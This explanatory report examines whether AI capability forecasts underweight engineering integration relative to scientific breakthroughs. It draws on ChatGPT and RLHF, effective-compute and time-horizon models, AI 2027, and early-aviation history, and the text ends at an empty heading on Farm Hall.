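# Do AI Forecasters Underweight Engineering Integration Relative to Scientific Breakthroughs?

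## What is the difference between a breakthrough and engineering integration?

Governments, companies and safety researchers plan around forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Progress can come from a scientific breakthrough, which is a new idea that makes a new kind of machine possible, or from engineering integration, in which developers get existing methods, data, tools and software to work together. It is an open question whether forecasters give engineering integration too little weight.

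Neglecting engineering integration could make a forecast too late or too early. Forecasters who expect progress to require a new idea will predict too late a date if known parts combine into an unexpectedly capable system. They could also predict the system's effects too early by counting from its first impressive demonstration, when a hospital or a bank may need years to fit it into its work.

### How developers build an AI product

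Many current AI products are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building such products as a sequence of stages, though in practice the stages overlap.

Developers first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. In the next stage, pretraining, software runs this text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token better. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Researchers usually measure a run's size by its compute, the number of operations (FLOP) it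 performs. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts the next token. The textbook author Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model receives the first three words, its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The pretraining loss is the average of this value over all tokens. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 20% would have a loss of 1.61 on that token, and a better model that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

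A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on, so losses can only be compared on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses losses that OpenAI recently published for 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed sample from its own codebase. A lower loss is not the same as success at a task, although Raschka is struck by how well the two correlate.

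A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions like it, as web pages often do. Post-training is further training that makes the model answer the question instead. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Training on checkable tasks has helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

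The harness, also known as scaffolding, is software around the trained model that gives it tools, memory, retries and checks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) list tools, prompting methods and scaffolding among the techniques that can raise performance at low cost. The product is the whole system that a customer uses. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

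### Definitions and three tests

A scientific breakthrough is a new principle or method that the field could not have assembled from what it already had. Engineering integration means combining known methods, data, tools and software into one working system. Growth in compute is neither, so it is a separate cause of progress. A company that trains the same kind of model on ten times as many chips may get a much better model without discovering or combining anything new.

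Three questions help to sort an advance into one class or the other:

1. Had researchers already published the parts?
2. Did the gain need a new principle, one that no arrangement of the existing parts would have supplied?
3. Could an informed expert, shown the parts beforehand, have predicted the result?

In a clear case of integration the answers are yes, no and yes, and in a clear breakthrough they are no, yes and no. Few real cases fit either pattern neatly. Even ChatGPT, which looks easy to classify, is hard to place on the question about prediction.

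### ChatGPT as a test case

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), the company started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. It then used the same training method as for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The public could use the resulting model for free through a chat window.

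*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already described the method in March. The team started from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned the model on these answers. Next, the contractors ranked competing answers from the model, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers scored well with the reward model. The contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

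ChatGPT therefore counts as integration by the publication test. Its network design was even older, and The Decoder, an AI news site, traces it to Google researchers in 2017. ChatGPT also counts as integration by the principle test, because OpenAI said it used the same methods as InstructGPT.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew much the same conclusion in January 2023. He said ChatGPT was not particularly innovative "in terms of underlying techniques" (NYU Tandon, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*) but was "well put together" (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*). LeCun later wrote that he was correcting a public perception and had no objection to OpenAI's work. According to Carpenter, AI researchers generally agreed with him.

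The public response to ChatGPT was far greater than its novelty would suggest. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, puts GPT-3 at one million users within two years of its release. ChatGPT had a million in five days and 100 million in two months. Putting the parts together well was evidently not trivial, because Meta had just failed with comparable technology. Carpenter recounts that Meta withdrew the demonstration of its science model, Galactica, after three days because the model proved so biased and uninformed.

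Whether an expert could have predicted ChatGPT depends on whether the outcome is the system's quality or its popularity. Someone who had read Ouyang and colleagues in the spring of 2022 had good reason to expect that a newer base model trained the same way would make a helpful assistant, but nothing in their results suggested it would have 100 million users by the following winter. The prediction test therefore needs a stated outcome. Popularity is also weak evidence about capability, since a free product with an easy interface can spread quickly regardless of how capable it is.

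### When the tests disagree

Training on human feedback counted as a known component by 2022, but five years earlier it looked more like a discovery. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. Having a person score everything the agent did was impractical, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers, which then scored the agent in the person's place. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

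Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic approach was not new. Their algorithm followed the outline of work from 2012 and 2014, they asked for comparisons much as another 2012 paper had, and they took the formula for turning comparisons into rewards from a 1952 statistical model. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, moving from problems with about four degrees of freedom to Atari games and simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom.

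This work is integration if the test is whether its central idea had already been published. It is closer to a breakthrough if the test is whether the result could have been predicted, since earlier results on small problems gave no assurance that so little feedback would suffice on large ones. Whether it introduced a new principle depends on whether making an old idea practical counts as a new idea. A strict reading of the definitions would call the work integration, but most methods in machine learning have precursors, so applying that reading everywhere could leave no breakthroughs at all. Treating every new combination as a new method could likewise leave nothing to call integration.

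Whether a method counts as a breakthrough also depends on the date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was arguably new in 2017, but it was a standard component by 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described their work as a direct application of it to language models. A forecaster's errors should be judged against the components available when the forecast was made, and borderline methods are best reported as borderline.

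### The case for integration, and a rival view

*Scale, schlep, and systems*, an October 2023 essay by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was an early argument that integration deserves more attention. They attributed the surprising progress of language models to scale and "schlep". Scale meant larger models, more data and more compute, used more efficiently over time. "Schlep", a Yiddish word for tedious hauling, meant the remaining, unglamorous work of improving prompts, building in fact-checking, preparing specialised datasets for fine-tuning, adding tools such as web search, and doing a lot of ordinary software engineering. They compared language models to engines and the finished systems to cars and jet planes, which need many other parts as well as an engine.

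Cotra and Piper called scale "by far the biggest factor" in the improvement so far. More boldly, they expected integration work, or "schlep", to bring major economic change within a decade on its own, even if nobody ever trained a larger model than GPT-4. That prediction has not been cleanly tested, because companies kept training better models. Scale and schlep also reinforce each other. Cotra and Piper give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work step by step. It helps only models that are already large, and it helps the larger ones more, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between scale and schlep.

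ChatGPT was one of their main examples. They wrote that it differed from InstructGPT essentially in presentation, user experience and marketing, and that this small difference separated a tool for a few researchers from a mass product. That is a little too strong, because ChatGPT was also trained on new conversational data, but the broad contrast holds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), accepts in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI involves a variety of methods, but argues that they mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. On this view, a forecaster who tracked pretraining loss would capture most of what matters. The InstructGPT results give this view some support. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if prompted carefully, and when Ouyang and colleagues gave it worked examples in the prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to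 71%. Part of the gain therefore came from making the base model's existing abilities easier to use. But an ability that nobody can use matters little when forecasting what people can get done with a system, and making it usable takes additional time.

### Integration and deployment

Cotra and Piper also used "schlep" to cover fitting language models into people's workflows. This differs from making a system more capable, and it can make a forecast wrong in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues separate the two, treating system integration as one stage and deployment as the next. Deployment here means fitting a working system to real tasks, organisations and rules.

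A test under favourable conditions helps to separate deployment delays from technical ones. Suppose a coding agent can finish a substantial project in a clean test environment, but a bank will not let it work on the payment software until auditors have approved it. That is a deployment delay. If the agent cannot finish the project even in the test environment, the obstacle is technical. Auto-GPT, an early program that repeatedly prompted a language model to work towards a goal, had a technical problem of this kind in 2023. Cotra and Piper reported complaints that it kept doing more research instead of starting the task. Better integration or a better model might have fixed this, but organisational change would not have.

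The boundary is less sharp for interfaces. ChatGPT's chat window barely changed what the underlying model could do, but it let many more people use it, and individuals adopted it very quickly. Deployment is harder in organisations with old software and legal duties.

### What would count as underweighting

A single wrong forecast proves little. Evidence of underweighting would be repeated errors in the same direction that trace to integration. Capability forecasts and deployment forecasts need separate scores, because a forecaster who consistently predicts capabilities too late and deployment too early could look accurate on average.

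It is hard to identify what caused a forecasting error. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to gain some ability in 2030, assuming that training compute would double every year. Compute instead quadrupled every year, and the ability arrived in 2026. By then compute had grown by a factor of 256, as much as the forecaster expected by 2030, so the compute assumption may explain the whole error. If compute had grown as assumed and no new method had appeared, integration would be the most likely explanation.

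People disagree about whether some methods, such as training on human feedback, are breakthroughs or integration, and this complicates the scoring. Critics who classify this training as integration will find more neglected integration in forecasts from the early 2020s than critics who classify it as a breakthrough. Scorers should classify disputed methods before looking at which forecasts went wrong.

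## Where does integration enter an AI forecast?

A forecaster can leave engineering integration out, extrapolate a trend that already includes it, or estimate it separately. Extrapolation works for as long as developers keep improving their systems at the same pace. Only a separate estimate lets a critic check afterwards how much the forecaster expected integration to contribute. Deployment is a separate question, and most capability forecasts have no term for it.

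### Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could take over every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a report by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

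An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Perhaps researchers who picture a whole job allow extra decades for integrating the tasks. But the gap between their forecasts for tasks and jobs may also come from the wording of the questions. Answers in the same survey differed greatly depending on whether Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability. Respondents didn't break down their dates, so we can't tell how much integration they assumed. Grace and colleagues told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the question didn't cover deployment.

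Forecasting platforms have the same gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that, as of February 2025, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, where members of the public predict events, was mid-2030. To count, a system must pass cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also be a single unified system, so a collection of specialised subsystems that developers had cobbled together would not count, even if it had all the required abilities.

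### Compute-based models

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors had little room for "schlep", which she later argued was important. The report used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods. Cotra then projected cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and predicted that the system would arrive in the year when a developer could afford the training run. Her median was 2050. The forecast had no separate term for tools or other software around the model, so integration could bring that date forward only by making training more efficient.

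One of Cotra's anchors was the compute a human brain uses while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many, yet GPT-4 clearly could not replace an adult worker. Cotra had put little weight on that anchor, but the comparison still shows that a compute total means little without an account of the methods that turn compute into ability.

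Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model starts from a similar compute requirement and adds a feedback loop. Davidson divided AI research and development into tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. Each automated task speeds up research, which brings the next one sooner. He counted a task as automatable if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year. This definition allows for some integration and deployment work, but caps it at a year per task. Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

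### Effective compute

Compute-based models usually track progress in effective compute, which expresses better methods as if they were extra chips. In its fullest form:

effective compute = physical compute × pretraining efficiency × post-training gain

Each factor measures growth since a base year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 each year, and that pretraining efficiency and post-training enhancements each grow by a factor of about 3. They use "post-training" broadly, to include tools, prompting and scaffolding as well as further training. The factors compound as follows.

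| Factors included | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 4.5 | 20 |
| Physical compute and pretraining efficiency | 13.5 | 182 |
| All three | 40.5 | 1,640 |

A forecaster who left out the post-training gain would underestimate effective compute after two years by a factor of nine. The real systems would not necessarily be nine times more capable than expected, because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute. The error is easier to judge in time. A milestone that needed 1,640 times the starting effective compute would arrive after two years, but this forecaster would expect it after two years and ten months. The error grows in proportion to the time until the milestone, so one that is ten years away would seem to be about fourteen years away.

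The post-training figure has the weakest support. It is an informal estimate by Anthropic, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reuse to compare GPT-2 with GPT-4. They estimate that physical compute grew about 10,000-fold between the two models and that better pretraining multiplied this by between 5 and 50. Post-training adds a further factor of about 20, bringing the total close to ten million. That 20 is the assumed threefold yearly gain compounded over 2.75 years, so the comparison does not independently confirm the estimate. The physical compute figure is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval for yearly growth from 2022 to 2024 of 1.5 to 11.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the inputs complement each other, so developers cannot expect large gains in one to make up indefinitely for a lack of the others.

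Davidson, Denain and colleagues measure individual improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a search tool raises the score to 50%. If the developer would have needed five times the training compute to reach 50% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5. On a test where search doesn't help, the gain is 1. A forecaster who multiplies the best gains from different tests will therefore predict too much progress.

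### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI agent try every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

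Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the probability of success is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

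Each agent in these tests is a model plus a harness. Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. The horizon therefore depends on pretraining, later training, the harness and METR's own adjustments. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone who extends that trend implicitly assumes that integration will keep contributing as it has so far.

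A forecaster does not need to know what causes a trend while its growth rate is steady, but does when the rate changes. After METR's measurements showed faster growth, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an analysis of the update, attributed part of the acceleration to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of compute. Someone looking only at the trend line could not tell whether the boost was temporary or lasting. The choice of harness seems less likely to explain the acceleration for recent models. When METR (2026) tried GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for their own models, neither did significantly better than in METR's general-purpose harnesses.

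The horizon is also less precise than it looks on a smooth chart. METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Increasing the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

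The measure leaves out almost all of deployment, because its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of a particular company. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that agents do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may reflect missing abilities rather than slow deployment. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI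 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tested models remained weaker at judgment than at coding, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the numbers that best fit the known results:

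expected score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the results to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale, GPT-4 has about 126 points in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 has about 162 in June 2026.

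Harness improvements can also affect this trend. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources that often use different harnesses for different models. A score may therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

Ho and colleagues also relate capability, C, to training compute, F, through C = k ln F + b. An improvement that adds ΔC to a model's capability then has a compute-equivalent gain of exp(ΔC/k). With their average k of 0.168, adding 0.3 units is equivalent to using about 6 times the compute. But k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 across three families of Llama models, and the same improvement would be equivalent to about 12 times the compute at the low end of that range and 4.5 times at the high end. Any forecast that converts integration into compute this way has the same uncertainty.

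Ho and colleagues tested how well a trend forecasts through a change of method by extending it from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The forecast was only slightly too low over the next year, even though they chose the least favourable starting date. Over longer periods the error could be larger. Their best-fitting break in the trend came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast using the old rate would be about one unit too low after three years, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The break is uncertain, because the same procedure found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

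### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Scenarios can give dates for both integration and breakthroughs. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes, month by month, a company automating its own AI research. Its early timing is based partly on METR's trend, which already includes integration. The scenario also dates specific algorithmic breakthroughs to March 2027, including a way for models to pass information between reasoning steps without putting it into words. Readers can check directly whether such an event happened, which they can't do with the median date from a survey.

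The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaces the story with equations. It extends METR's trend to a guessed time horizon at which an AI could do all of a leading company's coding, and calculates the effective compute required to get there. The trend can change as growth in compute slows and as AI speeds up research. After coding is automated, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments, until AI can replace the human researchers and then improve itself.

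Integration enters through METR's trend and through the modellers' guess at the horizon needed to automate coding. If benchmark tasks are much tidier than real engineering, the modellers must require a longer horizon before they count coding as automated. The model covers deployment only inside the AI company, because its main output is the speed of AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model has no separate term for shortages of training data. Since *AI 2027*, changes to the model had moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later, a larger effect than that of new evidence.

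A researcher at METR objected that the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to the time horizon and, with 33 parameters, hard to understand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with eight parameters. Having fewer parameters makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but does not by itself separate integration from other research progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that their own model had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and they presented several simple extrapolations alongside it.

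### Forecasts that count integration openly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called integration "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the term to mean removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, and his examples included training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolding. He counted these gains in addition to those from physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which he estimated at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. He expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into something more like remote co-workers by 2027.

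Aschenbrenner did not give unhobbling a yearly rate, so readers can check the direction of its effect but not the size. The metaphor also suggests a limit, because once a model can fully use an existing ability, unhobbling that ability brings no further gain. Anthropic's informal factor of 3, however, implies gains that compound every year. Both views could be right if each new generation of models brings new unused abilities, but a forecaster has to make that assumption explicit.

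*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the difference with two forecasts, one for agents with a simple harness ("low elicitation") and one for agents with the best public harnesses ("high elicitation"). "Elicitation" here means the effort put into drawing out a model's capabilities.

Pimpale and colleagues first tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. For the agent forecasts, they chose a two-step method that uses a straight line to predict the best model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. This method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on the leading models, compared with 19.7 points when they started from training compute instead of release date. Release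 date may work better because it picks up anything that improves over time, including later training.

The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The harness made a large difference at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

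The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they were 55% and 66%. The team also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research where 1 matches the human experts, but had too little data for a high-elicitation forecast. The choice of harness changed the date when agents were forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified from January 2028 with low elicitation to around March 2026 with high elicitation.

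On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast of 87% was closer, though a little too high. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), put the best score at 75% around GPT-5's release that August, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The low-elicitation forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4 had already solved about 67% in mid-2025 with little more than a command line, and 74% with a fuller setup.

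Pimpale and colleagues projected a gap of 33 points, but for that model it was only about 7. This is probably because companies had begun training their models to use tools, so a plain harness held them back less. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too cautious because it didn't account for reasoning models. Because they made separate forecasts, we can see that they were nearly right about the best complete systems but overestimated how much those systems would continue to depend on elaborate harnesses.

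### What different people expect progress to need

Yann LeCun argues that systems trained mainly to predict text lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn such models. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so he thinks a high score on familiar tasks may show only that a model has seen many similar ones. Yet when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, Chollet called the result an important step forward. People who regard o3 as existing reinforcement learning methods applied to an existing kind of model could count that result as integration.

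Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the years of easy gains from scaling were ending and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn a skill from few examples. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that reaching human-level AI will probably require both further scaling and innovation, perhaps including one or two more major breakthroughs.

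Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much more from scale. He has long argued that compute, plentiful data and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale matter more than clever techniques. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author doubted this forecast. The predicted period has now begun. METR's November results show that publicly available models still lacked some research judgment, although companies may have stronger unreleased models.

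Kokotajlo gives a reason to discount claims that a new idea is essential. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he describes the past decade of deep learning as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". This record counts against confident predictions that progress will stall, but it does not show whether developers overcame the earlier limits with new principles or with better combinations of old ones. Kokotajlo considers it plausible that two limits remain, in learning continuously from experience and in learning from as little data as people need.

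Others expect powerful AI to come from many parts. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson argued that competence mostly accumulates through many modest tools and pieces of knowledge, spread across many organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights could let one project improve itself and pull far ahead. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* is closer to Hanson's view. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services, including some that help to build new ones, with no need for a single agent that does everything. Current products, with their tools and harnesses, partly fit this description, but one general model now does many jobs that Drexler would assign to separate services.

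Continual learning is a practical test of these positions. Developers can already give a model written notes, a searchable record of past work and periodic retraining. If combining these lets an AI system learn a job over months as an employee does, integration will have removed one of the main limits that sceptics name. If such systems keep making mistakes that a person would learn to avoid, even with good records and frequent retraining, the case for a missing principle will be stronger.

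## Did earlier technologies wait for new science or for the assembly of known parts?

The argument over continual learning resembles those that preceded many earlier inventions, when some experts thought the machine needed a discovery and others thought engineers already had the parts. For the older technologies, we know which side was right. Forecasts about flight and the atomic bomb are especially useful because the forecasters recorded their reasoning in detail.

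### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb was one of the best-known astronomers in the United States. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article for *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, he argued that a flying vehicle able to carry even one man would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He returned to the subject in an article for *The Independent*. Todayinsci, a collection of science quotations, dates that article to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

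Newcomb's most famous sentence comes from the version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906). He thought it practically proved that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could be "united in a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances". When he signed the preface in June 1906, the Wrights had already flown 24 miles in one flight, although few people had watched and many newspapers doubted them.

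Newcomb's main technical argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold (2³) but its wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's toy that could carry an insect.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a fixed design and speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. Engineers can also change the design as they enlarge it. Newcomb conceded this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed it out, and said that his law applied only to machines built on the same model. The restricted law no longer ruled out a large flying machine of a new design.

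In 1901 he wanted a new metal that, in a sheet 20 metres square and one millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could weigh up to about 2,500 kg per cubic metre, slightly less than aluminium. The missing property was therefore stiffness, which the Wrights got from the arrangement of the parts, using a cloth-covered wooden frame braced with wire.

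Newcomb's list of known forces was also out of date. He asked whether "electricity or steam" could drive the machine and did not mention the petrol engine, which car makers had been improving since the 1880s. He also argued from history that people almost never solved an old problem until they discovered "some agency of which they have had no conception". He concluded, "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," which clearly states the breakthrough view.

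### What the Wright brothers took from others and what they added

Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask for material on flight. The brothers took the idea of curved wings and tables of lift from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, and the design for a pair of wings braced like a bridge from the engineer Octave Chanute. Chains like those on bicycles drove their propellers. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower in roughly six weeks, with a crankcase of commercial aluminium alloy.

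The brothers' largest addition was control. They expected the pilot to keep correcting the machine's balance, as a cyclist does, whereas many earlier designers had wanted a machine that would balance itself. By 1902 the Wrights could control their glider about all three axes. Twisting the wings rolled it left or right, a surface at the front raised or lowered the nose, and a movable rudder at the back turned the nose sideways.

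They also had to replace bad data. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from the standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the wing area, V the airspeed and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k converts these into a force. The accepted value of k was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), but the Wrights' measurements gave about 0.0033, so the old value alone made the calculated lift 50% too high. In late 1901 the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and measured C for dozens of model wings. They had no usable theory of propellers, so they treated each blade as a wing travelling in a spiral and designed it from the same data. Their propellers turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into useful thrust.

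On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet. Nine days earlier, the machine of Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian, had crashed into the Potomac for the second time, even though its engine was about four times as powerful as the Wrights'. In a review reprinted by Todayinsci, Chanute wrote of "three intelligent but unfortunate attempts by others" before the Wrights' apparent success.

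By the tests from the beginning of this report, most of the parts of the Wrights' airplane were known, and it needed no new law of nature. Whether its control system counts as a known part is disputed. The Wrights patented their method, but an English inventor, Matthew Boulton, had patented movable surfaces for sideways balance in 1868, apparently without influencing them. The Wrights' work is best described as integration that included a good deal of original research. They spent more than four years on it, much of that time finding out things that nobody knew.

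Anyone who predicted flight from the availability of its parts would therefore have expected it too early. Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered machine lifted off its rails in 1894, but it lacked adequate control, and another nine years passed before the Wrights flew. As with self-driving cars a century later, an early demonstration made the remaining work look shorter than it was.

Newcomb's forecast about deployment held up longer than his forecast about flight itself. He expected a flying machine to carry only its owner and to compete little with trains and ships. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane, in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time, and aeroplanes did not carry more passengers than ships across the Atlantic until the late 1950s. He was still doubtful about progress in 1908, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908). Three years later, Scientific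 American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* contrasted his sentence about known substances with a pilot's journey halfway across the continent.

### Farm Hall: physics or industrial effort?

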